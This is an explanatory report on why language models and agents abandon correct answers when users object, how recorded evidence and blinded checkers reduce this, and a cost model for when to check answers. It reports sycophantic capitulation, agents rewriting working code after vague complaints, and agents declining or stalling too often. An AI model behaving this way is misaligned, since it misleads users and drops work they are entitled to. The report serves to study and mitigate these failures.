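Two differences in design could explain why Lee's models gained and Tran's lost. Lee's models had room to reason, while Tran's answered briefly, and Tran makes no claim about step-by-step reconsideration. Lee's models also chose from four options, so one that dropped a wrong answer and picked another at random would be right a third of the time, whereas a random guess at a trivia question is almost never right. But neither difference explains Tran's high spoil rate, because Lee's models spoiled far fewer answers even with only 96 tokens.

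The spoil rate may be better explained by whether the model can work out the answer again, as it can with a calculation but not with the name of a film director. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026), users pushed back on correct answers to hard puzzles. With reasoning switched off, models conceded in 3.0% of conversations about puzzles they usually solved and in 38.6% of conversations about puzzles they didn't usually solve. At the maximum reasoning setting, they never adopted the user's answer to these puzzles.

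That still doesn't explain GPT-5.2, which gave up more than half of its right answers even though it could have worked through the questions again. Models evidently differ in how they respond to doubt, and the wording matters too. GPT-5.2 gave up only 30 right answers after "You are wrong!", less than half as many as after the milder "Are you sure?", but Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave up 93 of 131 after "You are wrong!" and only 9 after "Are you sure?". *Who Flips?* (2026) challenged seven leading models with counterarguments and found that accuracy was a poor guide to how often they gave up right answers. Newer versions have since replaced most of the models in these tests, so a company needs its own figures. It can get them by replying with bare objections to answers it already knows to be right or wrong.

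An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, which gives users more occasions to object. Jittham (2026), in *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, simulated such objections by having six models judge whether hotel reviews were genuine and then questioning their verdicts. The models changed 4% to 11% of their verdicts after "Are you sure? Please reconsider your answer." They changed 15% to 34% when the user contradicted them. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 changed 24.5% after a contradiction, so the ability to reason at length didn't prevent these changes.

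Jittham found that contradicting the models lowered their accuracy, but the size of the drop is unclear. On average, the models changed 19.4% of all verdicts from right to wrong and 6.1% from wrong to right, which should have lowered accuracy by about 13 points, but Jittham reports a drop of 6.3. The models were also older and had no tools to defend a verdict, so the rates may not hold for an agent that can run a test.

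### Recording the evidence before the complaint

Bui (2026), in *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, tested agents that did have such evidence. In one session, Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote software to handle website logins and ran its tests successfully. A simulated user then said the cookie handling "doesn't seem right. Redo it." The agent apologized, rewrote the code and broke three of the 153 hidden tests it had been passing.

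Bui, a researcher at Google, took the remedy from *Thinking in Bets*, Annie Duke's book on decision-making. Duke advises people to write down what they believe, why, and how sure they are before they learn how a decision turned out, because the outcome biases their memory of the evidence. For an agent, the user's complaint corresponds to the outcome, so the agent lists the main claims its work depends on before it reads the user's reply. It gives each claim a probability of being true and notes the evidence, such as a passing test, or says the claim is a guess. It also lists the approaches it has ruled out.

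When the reply arrives, the agent works out which claims it concerns and responds in one of four ways:

| Recorded confidence in the claim | The reply names no specific fault | The reply names a specific fault |
|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | Keep the work and ask which case failed | Test the reported fault and revise only if the test confirms it |
| Under 50% | Ask one question if several uncertain claims could be at fault | Fix that claim and leave the rest alone |

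In the login example, the agent with a record had given 95% confidence to the claim about cookies and cited a passing test. It kept the code, explained how it worked and asked which case needed changing, and all 153 tests still passed.

Bui tried three schedules for writing the record. An "Always-On" agent writes one before every user reply. An "On-Demand" agent first rates its overall confidence and writes the full record only if the rating is below 90%, which suits unfinished work. A "Draft-First" agent, which has no user to answer, lists the claims behind its draft and re-checks the least certain ones before submitting.

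The largest effect came in a test of patch review. Five Gemini models judged whether a fixed piece of code met each of its requirements, received a bare complaint and judged again. They reversed 744 of 6,074 correct verdicts that a requirement was met (12.2%) when they had no record, and one of 6,130 (0.02%) when they had an Always-On record. The complaint lowered the models' confidence by about the same amount whether the code met the requirement or not, so it didn't help them find the real faults. The models only gave verdicts and didn't edit the code, so the near-zero rate doesn't show that a record would protect a program while an agent works on it.

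A smaller experiment is better evidence about timing. The same five models each reviewed 20 finished reports and calculations, for a total of 100 trials. In 75 trials, the draft was good and the user's criticism was mistaken. In the other 25, the draft had a flaw and the criticism was valid.

| | Passing after review | Good drafts broken | Flawed drafts fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No record | 58% | 41 of 75 | 24 of 25 |
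| Record written after the complaint | 65% | 34 of 75 | 24 of 25 |
| Record written before the complaint | 89% | 9 of 75 | 23 of 25 |

The agents in the last two rows followed the same instructions for writing and using the record. They differed only in whether they had read the complaint when they wrote the record, and this accounted for 24 of the 31 points gained. Bui's explanation is that an agent that has read an objection plays down its earlier evidence and writes a record that agrees with the critic.

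The weaker models gained most. The strongest, Gemini 4.0 Argon, passed 19 of 20 reports without a record and 18 with one.

### When a record adds little or does harm

Much of the benefit may come from the instruction to stand firm. In a separate run of the report test, Bui gave the agents only an instruction not to change their work unless the reply gave new evidence. An average of 92% of their reports passed, compared with 94% for agents with the full record and 64% for those with neither. This is encouraging because an instruction is easy to add, but the result may not carry over to other models. A similar instruction had no measurable effect on Qwen3-4B in Lee's short-reply test.

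Telling a model to stand firm can also keep it from acting on valid objections. While Gemini 3.5 Flash was still writing code, the stand-firm instruction led it to leave the code unchanged after 6 of 11 valid bug reports. With the record, it attempted a fix after all 11 valid reports it received. But it finished only one more of the 17 tasks with the record than with the stand-firm instruction, and it finished as many with no special instructions as with the record.

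In a test on financial questions, an Always-On record cut the share of tasks that Gemini 3.8 Flash passed from 74% to 42%. The models' first answers were often wrong, and more than 70% of the simulated user's replies contained helpful hints, but after recording a confident guess, the model kept its wrong answer despite a useful correction. When it wrote the record after reading the hint, it passed 78%. The strongest model, whose first answers were better, lost only two points with the Always-On record.

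Agents with a record also completed fewer coding tasks when simulated users mixed mistaken complaints with valid bug reports. Across four models, agents without a record completed 35 of 80 tasks, On-Demand agents 29 and Always-On agents 22. The On-Demand schedule did help Gemini 3.8 Flash fix more real bugs, 17 of 23 instead of 12. On-Demand agents also wrote far fewer extra tokens than Always-On agents, about 2,700 per session compared with 17,500. At the mid-range price of $10 per million tokens, these would cost about 3 cents and 18 cents.

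An agent can also carry an old complaint into a new record. In one session, an agent's program met all six of its goals, and the agent rightly left it unchanged after a vague complaint. In its next record, however, the agent wrote that the program needed revision and cited the complaint as evidence. When the user complained again, the agent rewrote the program, and the new version met only one of the six goals. Records therefore need to keep test results separate from users' comments.

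The users in Bui's study were simulated, and when their criticism was mistaken, they usually objected briefly without giving a failing case. Real users often make a valid point and a mistaken one in the same message. All five models belong to Google's Gemini family, and Bui set the 50% and 90% thresholds by hand. A company that uses another model would have to test the method again, starting by comparing a full record with the plain instruction to stand firm.

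### Re-checking the weakest claim without a user

The Draft-First tests measured how much an agent gains by looking for its own weak points before anyone complains. On 500 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic problems, accuracy rose by 1.0 to 5.0 points across four models. Only the weakest model's gain remained statistically significant after Bui corrected for the number of comparisons. The evidence was stronger for an improvement in calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy. The models' overconfidence fell by 11 to 21 points.

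The models had no tools in this test, so they could re-examine a claim only by reconsidering it. This may still have worked better than a bare "Are you sure?" because the model had to name the step it trusted least. The prompt also told it to change its answer only if it found a concrete contradiction or a calculation error. When models answered financial questions without access to documents, the same method raised scores by 2.4 to 7.9 points.

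In coding, the agents could run tests. Gemini 4.0 Argon's pass rate on a set of long programming tasks rose from 58.4% to 66.4% in one agent framework and from 73.2% to 79.5% in another, although chance could explain either gain. Draft-First agents used 5% to 151% more tokens than ordinary ones on short tasks, but 27% to 41% fewer on long coding runs because they wasted less effort on unproductive edits.

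A simple review before submission did nearly as well as the Draft-First agent. On 30 of the programming tasks, the ordinary agent passed 16, an agent that saved its progress at intervals passed 19, one that reviewed its changes passed 21 and the Draft-First agent passed 22. Extra checking sometimes seemed to hurt. On 64 short command-line tasks, Gemini 4.0 Argon passed 29 without the procedure and 21 with it, a difference that was not quite statistically significant. A company would do well to try the plain review first and add the list of claims only if it improves the results.

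### Keeping the objection out of the check

A company can prevent an objection from influencing a check by running the check before the user replies and storing the result. If the user then objects, the assistant already has evidence it gathered without knowing what the user wanted to hear. The finance test shows why the company should store the evidence itself, such as the page found or the test passed, and not just a confidence score.

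If the company can't afford to check answers in advance, it can run the check only when a user objects, and hide the objection from the checker. The checker, either a fresh copy of the model or a different model, gets only the question and the answer.

Telling the checker to ignore the objection is not enough. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, asked two models to take sides in 60 disputes, such as one between roommates over cleaning. Both models tended to favor whichever side the prompt called the user's. Telling them to ignore this left much of the bias in place, and telling GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic made it favor the other side. A fresh copy that saw only labels such as "Person D" and "Person Q" could not favor the user because it didn't know which person that was. These disputes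 had no factual answer, but hiding the objection should also work when checking factual answers, since a checker can't defer to an objection it hasn't seen.

Telling the checker that the user won't see its report is unlikely to help either. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 and Claude 5 models on questions they had answered correctly. When the prompt included a user's false claim, the models' answers shifted toward it by a similar amount whether the user or only a private grader would read them. The shift seems to be due more to the claim's presence in the prompt than to sycophancy.

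Shapira and colleagues also found a drawback to choosing a less deferential model. Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggested answer 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. But when the suggestions came from a source described as reliable, Opus 5 adopted only 27% of them, although half were correct, while Sonnet 5 adopted 98%. A checker needs to revise its answer when it finds good evidence against it. Hiding the objection doesn't make the checker less likely to do so, whereas instructions against sycophancy tended to.

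An objection that gives a reason needs different handling, because the reason may be the best evidence available. Suppose a user says a museum closes at five after the assistant said six. The company can ask the checker which time is right without saying who proposed which. If the user pastes in an error message, the checker should see only that message.

Blinding keeps the objection from influencing the check, but the assistant that replies to the user has still read the objection and may overrule the result. In Christian and Mazor's experiment, GPT-4.1 followed its blinded copy 83% of the time when the copy agreed with the user and 76% when it didn't. The company could therefore require the assistant to accept the blinded result unless it can cite specific evidence against it, and could log the exceptions.

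Blinding also doesn't protect against poor evidence. Tran gave four models one retrieved sentence for each trivia question they had got wrong twice. They corrected 90 of 111 answers when the sentence contained the right answer and 20 of 330 when it didn't. Sentences without the answer also led the models to change between 22% and 70% of their right answers to wrong ones, though no user had objected. An assistant should keep its answer when a search finds nothing relevant.

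In the running example, a blinded check of the 261 disputed answers costs $8 a day, the same as an ordinary check, though preparing a clean prompt takes a little extra effort. Checking all 10,000 answers in advance would cost $300 but would also cover the answers that nobody disputes.

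## When a check is worth its cost

Spending $300 a day to check every answer makes sense only if the checks prevent more than $300 of harm a day. For a single answer, the comparison depends on five quantities. The error probability *p* is the chance that the answer is wrong, judged before the check. The stakes *L* are the loss if the user relies on a wrong answer. The other three are the check's repair rate *d*, spoil rate *h* and cost *c*. The running example gives all five, but a real company has to estimate *p* and *L*.

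If the answer is wrong, the check repairs it with probability *d* and saves *L*, so the expected saving is *pdL*. If the answer is right, the check spoils it with probability *h* and causes a loss of *L*, so the expected damage is (1 − *p*)*hL*. The company pays *c* in either case. The check is therefore worthwhile when

*pdL* > (1 − *p*)*hL* + *c*.

Dividing by *L* and moving the terms with *p* to the left gives *p*(*d* + *h*) > *c*/*L* + *h*. The error probability has to exceed a threshold, *p*\*:

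*p*\* = (*c*/*L* + *h*) / (*d* + *h*).

For a free check, this becomes *h* / (*d* + *h*), the break-even rule for reconsiderations expressed as an error rate. The formula assumes a spoiled answer does as much harm as one that was wrong from the start.

With the example's three-cent check, 80% repair rate and 1% spoil rate, the average check has these effects:

| Kind of answer | Saved by repairs | Lost by spoiling | Net gain after the $0.03 cost | Error probability | Threshold |
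|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual | $0.003 | $0.001 | −$0.028 | 4% | 38% |
| Working | $0.24 | $0.047 | $0.16 | 6% | 2.0% |
| Consequential | $32.00 | $4.60 | $27.37 | 8% | 1.2% |

The company should check working and consequential answers but not casual ones. The case for checking consequential answers is very strong, but the case for checking working answers depends on whether the cost includes users' time. If users wait half a minute for each check and their time is worth $20 an hour, the wait adds 17 cents to the cost. Checking working answers is then worthwhile only if more than 6.1% of them are wrong, and their error rate is just below that.

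### Why very high stakes still leave a threshold

As the stakes rise, the cost of the check matters less, but the spoil rate matters just as much. In the example, the threshold can't fall below 0.01 / 0.81, or about 1.2%, however large the loss. The threshold is practically the same with $500 at stake as with $5 million.

Suppose the assistant works out 1,000 drug doses with a well-tested calculator and gets only five (0.5%) wrong. The check in the example would fix four of those errors but make about ten correct doses wrong, a net increase of about six errors. At $500 per error, the check would add about $3,000 to the losses.

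For answers like these, it is better to spend money on a more careful check than on more checks. Cutting the spoil rate from 1% to zero would save $4.60 per consequential answer, about 150 times the price of the current check. The company could pay for a second source, or let the assistant change an answer only when the evidence against it is specific.

### What an objection changes

In the example, users dispute about 176 casual answers a day, of which 42 are wrong. A disputed casual answer therefore has a 24% chance of being wrong, which is six times the usual rate but below the 38% threshold. Checking one loses 1.2 cents on average, or only about $2 a day in total. A company might gladly pay that to keep users happy, but correcting the errors doesn't by itself justify the cost.

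An objection can also show that the company underestimated the stakes. At a 24% error probability, the check is worth its cost once the stakes exceed 16 cents, compared with $1.64 for a casual answer that nobody has disputed. If a user questions a museum's closing time and adds that the trip takes two hours, the loss from an error is clearly more than ten cents. The company should then raise its estimates of both *L* and *p*, and run the check.

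A user's silence changes the chance of error much less than an objection does. Undisputed working answers are still wrong 5.2% of the time and undisputed consequential answers 7.0%, so both remain well above their thresholds for checking.

### The policies compared in money

The daily loss under each policy, including the cost of the checks, depends heavily on the spoil rate:

| Policy | Checks a day | Loss at 1% spoil rate | Loss at 5% | Loss at 10% |
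|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 0 | $12,838 | $12,838 | $12,838 |
| Check disputed answers | 261 | $11,336 | $11,457 | $11,608 |
| Check 261 consequential answers | 261 | $5,694 | $10,497 | $16,500 |
| Check everything | 10,000 | $4,381 | $10,436 | $18,004 |
| Check working and consequential answers | 3,000 | $4,187 | $10,215 | $17,749 |

At the example's 1% spoil rate, checking only the answers users object to removes 12% of the loss. The company could remove 56% by running the same number of checks on consequential answers. Disputed answers are much more likely to be wrong, but about 176 of the 261 are casual ten-cent answers and only nine are consequential.

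Checking all 10,000 answers is $194 a day worse than checking only the working and consequential ones, because the 7,000 casual checks cost $210 and prevent about $16 of net harm. Either policy is still about $7,000 a day better than waiting for objections, so a company that can't sort its answers by stakes would do better to check all of them than to wait.

The ranking changes if users object to far more errors. If they objected to half of all wrong answers instead of 15%, and to no more right answers than before, the objection-triggered policy would lose $7,746 a day. It would match the best routine policy only if users objected to about 85% of errors. In the ChatGPT conversations that Potts and Sudhof studied, users visibly reacted to between 12% and 21% of failures.

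Even if users disputed 40% of the consequential errors, the policy would still lose $8,936 a day. If half of the valid objections to consequential answers came after the user had acted, the original daily loss of $11,336 would rise to $12,056.

A higher spoil rate is a more realistic reason to give up routine checking. At a spoil rate of 5%, the threshold for working answers rises to 6.6%, so the company should stop checking them. The best option is then to check only the 300 consequential answers, for a loss of $10,147. At about 5.8%, checking both working and consequential answers does no better than checking only after an objection. At 10%, it does much worse than not checking at all, and checking only after an objection becomes the best policy in the table because most right answers are then never checked.

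If an objection itself makes the assistant more likely to abandon a right answer, the comparison at 10% overstates how well the objection-triggered policy does. Still, the advantage of routine checking depends on a low spoil rate, and the example's 1% is an assumption.

### How often real checkers raise false alarms

Evidence from citation checking suggests that 1% is hard to achieve. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested automated checkers on correct bibliography entries and on entries with invented or altered details, measuring how many bad entries each checker caught and how many good ones it wrongly flagged. If an assistant acted on every flag and always replaced a bad entry with a good one, these figures would be its repair and spoil rates. The last column gives the resulting threshold for a free check, which is the lowest possible at any stakes.

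| Checker | Bad entries caught | Good entries flagged | Lowest threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.6% | 16.1% | 15% |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.7% | 41.1% | 33% |
| GPT-5.1 with database lookups | 96.7% | 47.8% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% | 44% |
| Rule-based program, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.0% | 3.7% | 3.6% |

With access to databases, GPT-5.1 caught more bad entries but also flagged more good ones, and the threshold hardly changed. The model tended to flag an entry as soon as one database had no match, even though each database lacks many real papers. The two-stage system in the last row avoided most of these false alarms by sending only the uncertain entries to the language model. But Kim and colleagues developed its rule-based program alongside the benchmark, so they treat its results as an upper limit.

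Kim and colleagues consider 2% a realistic rate of bad citations in papers submitted to conferences. At that rate, only about 16% of even Gemini 2.5 Pro's flags would be correct, so none of these systems should change entries on its own. An assistant's own citations may be wrong more than 2% of the time, which would strengthen the case for checking them. The tested models are no longer the newest, and rewording the prompt changed a model's false-alarm rate by 10 to 37 percentage points.

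A company can lower the spoil rate by having someone confirm each flag before the assistant acts on it. Suppose a checker flags 80% of the wrong consequential answers in the running example and 10% of the right ones, or about 47 answers a day. If the assistant acts on every flag, the loss on consequential answers rises from $12,000 to $16,209. If a person first reviews the flags, at $5 each, and judges nine in ten correctly, the loss falls to $4,983, including $234 for the reviews. The person reads 47 answers instead of 300, but users have to wait for the result.

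### A measured comparison of checking all steps and a few

*SWE-VERIFIER* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, 2026) compared checking every step a coding agent took with checking only selected steps, on 500 software tasks. A step is an action such as opening a file or editing a line. At a checked step, the agent proposed several alternative actions, and a model chose among them. In the selective version, a small trained model first scored the agent's proposed action, and the agent proposed alternatives only if the score was low.

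| Checking of the agent MiniMax-M2.7 | Steps checked | Tasks solved | Cost relative to no checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.5% | 1.00 |
| By the agent itself | 100% | 75.3% | 3.35 |
| By the small untrained model | 100% | 76.4% | 2.26 |
| By the small trained model | 3.4% | 77.2% | 1.09 |

When the agent checked every step itself, it solved no more tasks and the cost more than tripled. Zou and colleagues note that at some steps checking doesn't help or leads to a worse action. Results were similar for a second agent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which solved 72.6% of the tasks without checks, 72.7% when it checked every step itself and 74.3% with selective checking.

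The choice of which steps to check mattered, as well as the number. In a preliminary test, checking only the steps that ended a task solved 76.6% of the tasks, slightly more than checking every step, at little more than half the cost. Checking at regular intervals didn't bring the same benefit.

The 1.7-point gain for MiniMax-M2.7 is only slightly larger than the reported spread of ±1.4 points in its results without checking, so the gain's exact size is uncertain. The costs also leave out running the small model. The saving over checking every action is much clearer than the gain in accuracy. An action's apparent quality triggered the check, regardless of how much harm a mistake would do, so the experiment tests only the part of the rule that concerns *p*, not *L*.

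### Information value, free evidence and factory inspection

The rule is part of a much older theory about when to gather information, which Ronald Howard, a founder of decision analysis, set out in *Information Value Theory* (1966). The value of information is the expected gain from learning something before making a decision. In Howard's example, a company bids for a contract without knowing its own costs or the lowest rival bid. With his figures, learning the rival bid is worth 27 times as much as learning the costs, because it lets the company choose a much more profitable bid. If no possible finding would change the bid, the information is worth nothing.

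A year later, the statistician I. J. Good published *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967), a three-page note on evidence that costs nothing. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, goes through the proof. A person can choose an action now, or first make an observation and then choose the action that looks best. Let *P*(*E*) be the chance of observing *E*, and *U*(*A* | *E*) the expected value of action *A* after that observation. Good showed that

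Σ *P*(*E*) max *U*(*A* | *E*) ≥ max Σ *P*(*E*) *U*(*A* | *E*),

where each sum runs over the possible observations and each maximum over the actions. On the left, the person picks the best action for each observation. On the right, the person has to pick a single action for all of them, which can't do better on average. The two sides are equal only when the same action is best whatever the person observes. Good wasn't the first to find this result. Torsell traces versions of it to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a 1931 paper by Janina Hosiasson and a 1954 book by Leonard Savage.

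Good's theorem is consistent with the running example, in which even a free check does harm if the error rate is below 1.2%. The theorem assumes a decision-maker who weighs the new evidence against the old, whereas the example's assistant changes every answer that the check contradicts. Among 10,000 answers with a 1.2% error rate, the check would contradict about 99 wrong answers and 99 right ones. At any lower error rate, a contradicted answer is more likely to be right than wrong. An assistant that took this into account would keep the answer, so the check would neither help nor harm.

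In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz lists this kind of rational response among the proof's assumptions. The proof also assumes that learning a fact doesn't change how good the options are. Reading a plot summary before choosing a crime novel breaks that assumption, because it spoils the book. An assistant's check rarely changes the options in this way, but an assistant could well trust its checker too much.

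Manufacturers faced a similar choice when they received parts from suppliers. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) explains the all-or-none rule that the quality expert W. Edwards Deming set out in *Out of the Crisis*. If inspecting a part costs *k*₁ and repairing a product with a defective part costs *k*₂, the company should inspect every part when the share of defective parts exceeds *k*₁/*k*₂, and no parts otherwise. The threshold formula gives the same rule when inspection is perfect (*d* = 1 and *h* = 0), because *p*\* is then *c*/*L*.

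In one of Deming's examples, a television maker paid 30 cents to test each circuit, and a defective circuit cost $30 to fix later. Testing would pay only if more than 1% of the circuits were defective, but the actual rate was 0.015%. The company tested them all anyway and wasted nearly $18 on each set of 60 circuits. In a department store, by contrast, a 25-cent inspection could prevent a $500 correction. One transaction in a thousand contained a mistake, twice the break-even rate of one in two thousand, so the store should have inspected every transaction.

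In the running example, the best policy for each kind of answer is also to check all or none, because all answers of that kind have the same assumed error probability and stakes. If the company can tell which working answers are most doubtful, it can do better by checking only some of them. Deming's rule also requires a stable defect rate, and SPC for Excel advises companies that skip inspection to keep testing enough parts to confirm it. An AI company has the same reason to audit answers that it doesn't routinely check.

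Doctors use a closely related formula. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* (Böttcher and Felder, 2025) gives the lowest disease probability at which a test is worthwhile, a threshold that Pauker and Kassirer derived in 1980. It equals *p*\* if treating a sick patient does as much good as treating a healthy one does harm. The formula also allows the benefit and the harm to differ, which is useful for assistants. If a false alarm only leads the assistant to add a needless warning, it might cost $50 instead of $500. With an 80% detection rate, the threshold would then be 1.2%, even if the check raised false alarms on 10% of right answers.

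The medical theory also has an upper threshold for the probability of illness. Above it, the doctor should treat without testing, because the test costs money and might wrongly rule the illness out. Similarly, an assistant can doubt an answer so much that it should withdraw the answer without checking it.

### When an agent should check, act or decline

*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) applies this theory to agents that act on facts remembered from earlier sessions. In its example, an agent has a delivery address that a user gave it sixty days ago. The agent may use the address unchecked to send routine printed documents, but should confirm it before sending something valuable. The memory is equally reliable in both cases, so the agent could not decide when to check using any score based on the memory alone.

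They begin by showing that an agent should not value a check by how much it lowers the expected loss of an action it will take anyway, because on average the check doesn't lower that loss. Suppose the address has a 10% chance of being wrong and a misdelivery would cost $500, so the expected loss is $50. A check that is right 90% of the time confirms the address in 82% of cases and contradicts it in 18%. If it confirms the address, the chance of error falls to 1.2% and the expected loss to about $6. If it contradicts the address, they rise to 50% and $250. The average of the two losses, weighted by how often each occurs, is still $50. The check therefore has value only if its result might lead the agent to hold the parcel back.

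The agent therefore needs a third option besides acting and checking, which is to decline. Wang and colleagues prove that as the loss from a mistake grows, the best choice can go from proceeding to verifying and then to abstaining. To continue the delivery example, say that declining to send the parcel costs $5 and checking the address costs 90 cents:

| Loss if the parcel goes astray | Best choice | Reason |
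|---|---|---|
| Under $20 | Proceed | The possible saving doesn't cover the cost of the check |
| $20 to $320 | Verify | A confirmation makes sending the parcel worthwhile, and a contradiction stops it |
| Over $320 | Abstain | The risk that remains after a confirmation is too high for the check to pay |

Above $410, even a confirmed address would be too risky to use, so checking could not change the decision. Between $320 and $410, a confirmation would still justify sending the parcel, but the expected gain is less than 90 cents. If the check were perfect and cost less than $4.50, checking would remain the best choice no matter how high the stakes rose.

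The third stage depends on the assumption that the cost of declining stays at $5 while the potential loss grows. That is plausible for a parcel that can wait a day, but less so for an urgent medical question, where declining to answer can be as harmful as a wrong answer. An assistant that declined whenever the stakes were high would fail the people who most needed help.

### How the method performed in simulations

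Wang and colleagues built a system called AMV-Guard that runs after an agent plans an action and before the action is executed. It identifies which remembered facts the action depends on, estimates the chance that each is wrong, and runs the check with the highest expected value. After each result, it updates its estimates and selects the next step. If no single check is worthwhile, it evaluates pairs, because two checks can sometimes change a decision that neither would change alone. In development tests, evaluating pairs raised the share of safe actions allowed from 17% to 100%.

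The main test used ToolSandbox, a simulated environment where agents perform tasks such as sending messages and changing phone settings. The researchers altered many facts after the agents had stored them, which left two-thirds of the proposed actions harmful.

| Policy | Cases with a harmful action approved | Checking cost per case | Cases with any action approved | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
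| Always proceed | 66.7% | 0 | 100% | 68.2% |
| Always verify | 23.7% | 1.98 | 62.7% | 74.6% |
| Checks chosen in advance | 0% | 1.84 | 38.8% | 72.3% |
| AMV-Guard | 0% | 1.22 | 44.2% | 73.9% |

AMV-Guard's checking cost, measured in the benchmark's own units, was 34% lower than that of the version that chose its checks in advance. Neither approved a harmful action on the evaluated proposals. The "always verify" policy approved many harmful actions, partly because it didn't assess whether the remaining risk was acceptable after it finished its checks.

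AMV-Guard approved an action in only 44.2% of cases. It declined in 24.0%, and in the other 31.8% the agent finished without needing an approved action. AMV-Guard allowed every original proposal that was safe, but only a third were, which helps explain the low approval rate. A system can reach zero harm by refusing everything, so a company considering this method should look at the refusal rate alongside the harm rate. AMV-Guard also couldn't prevent every kind of mistake, and 7.0% of all episodes still ended in harm when errors in the agent's planning are counted.

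In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues kept the actions and evidence the same and changed only the loss from a mistake. AMV-Guard ran checks in none of the low-stakes cases, 15.8% of the medium-stakes ones and 62.8% of the high-stakes ones. At high stakes, it let no harmful actions through, while a version that ignored the stakes let them through in 64.2% of cases. But at medium stakes, AMV-Guard did no better than that version.

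The results were weaker in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, where the researchers tested only the core of the method. AMV-Guard cut checking costs by 21% compared with checks chosen in advance, but it approved harmful actions in 7.9% of cases and completed 28.0% of tasks, compared with 30.5% for the checks chosen in advance. An agent that always proceeded completed 35.5%, with harmful actions in 19.0% of cases. With only 100 tasks, the small differences between the two checking methods could be due to chance.

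Both tests included simulated consequences that AMV-Guard could use to estimate losses. Without such a signal, someone has to set the losses by hand, and a poor estimate will make the agent act when it should have checked, or decline when it should have acted.

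## Estimating the chance of error before anyone objects

A company that wants to check only its most doubtful working answers has to identify them before the user reacts. Several signals can help.

Researchers often grade such a signal by its AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more doubtful than a randomly chosen right one. A score of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. A signal can rank answers well and still give misleading probabilities. Conversely, *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that reports its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer. That confidence is perfectly calibrated but can't separate right answers from wrong ones.

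### Stated confidence

The simplest signal is the model's own estimate, given on request, of how likely its answer is to be right. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions and had them give a probability from 0 to 100% with each answer. It scored them by the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105.

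A model that guessed among the four options and always stated 25% confidence would score 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, at 0.367, although it was one of the newest. Within each generation, the larger model scored better, so a company that uses a small model to save money may also get less reliable confidence figures.

Some models give almost the same number every time. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, asked six leading models 41 questions about invented financial documents, three times each. When the models had only the relevant documents, two of them gave these results:

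| Model | Stated confidence | Answers | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90–100 | 123 | 82.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 90–100 | 97 | 94.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 80–89 | 20 | 65.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Under 80 | 6 | 83% |

A company has good reason to check an answer when Fable 5 states 80–89% confidence in it. GPT-5.6 Sol stated 98.5% confidence on average and never went below 90%, so its stated confidence is of little use to a company. Sánchez's automatic grader rejected some right answers because of their format, so the true gap between confidence and accuracy is probably smaller than the measured one.

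AUROC figures for stated confidence vary widely. In a small medical test, *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) reports 0.92 for GPT-5 and 0.64 for GPT-5 nano, though GPT-5 made only a handful of errors. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open mathematical conjectures it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling. Its stated chances of success were numerically inaccurate, but they ranked the conjectures with an AUROC of 0.71.

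The way a company asks for a model's confidence can also change the result. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compares three measures of confidence in five small Qwen2.5 models: a number, a label such as "fairly confident", and a choice between answering and passing. The three measures barely correlated. Stated confidence was 90 or higher for 13,121 of 15,000 answers, but the models passed on 27% of those questions when a wrong answer would have lost points. Larger models may be more consistent, but a company should still choose one wording and test it.

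### Hedges in the wording

Checking an answer for phrases such as "I think" or "might" takes almost no effort, and these phrases are the only signal that users also see. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, tested how informative they are. They gave five open-weight models 142 factual questions, each in a complete version and in one that did not name its subject. For example, a question about which tribe Geronimo led became one about which tribe "this chief" led.

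The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, so hedging distinguished wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of only 0.56, where 0.5 is chance. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, compared with 40.2% for unhedged ones.

When the subject was missing, the models asked for clarification a third of the time and otherwise guessed. Their error rate rose from 39.1% to 52.0%, but they hedged their wrong guesses barely more often than their other wrong answers. They said what they had assumed or mentioned that something was missing in only 27 of 471 attempted answers.

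If hedges were equally informative in the running example, a hedge would raise a working answer's error probability from 6% to about 12%, and the lack of one would lower it to about 5%. Both are well above the 2.0% threshold, so the company would check the answer either way. Hedges would affect the decision only if checks were more expensive, as they are when users' waiting time is included. The threshold is then 6.1%, and the company would check only the hedged answers.

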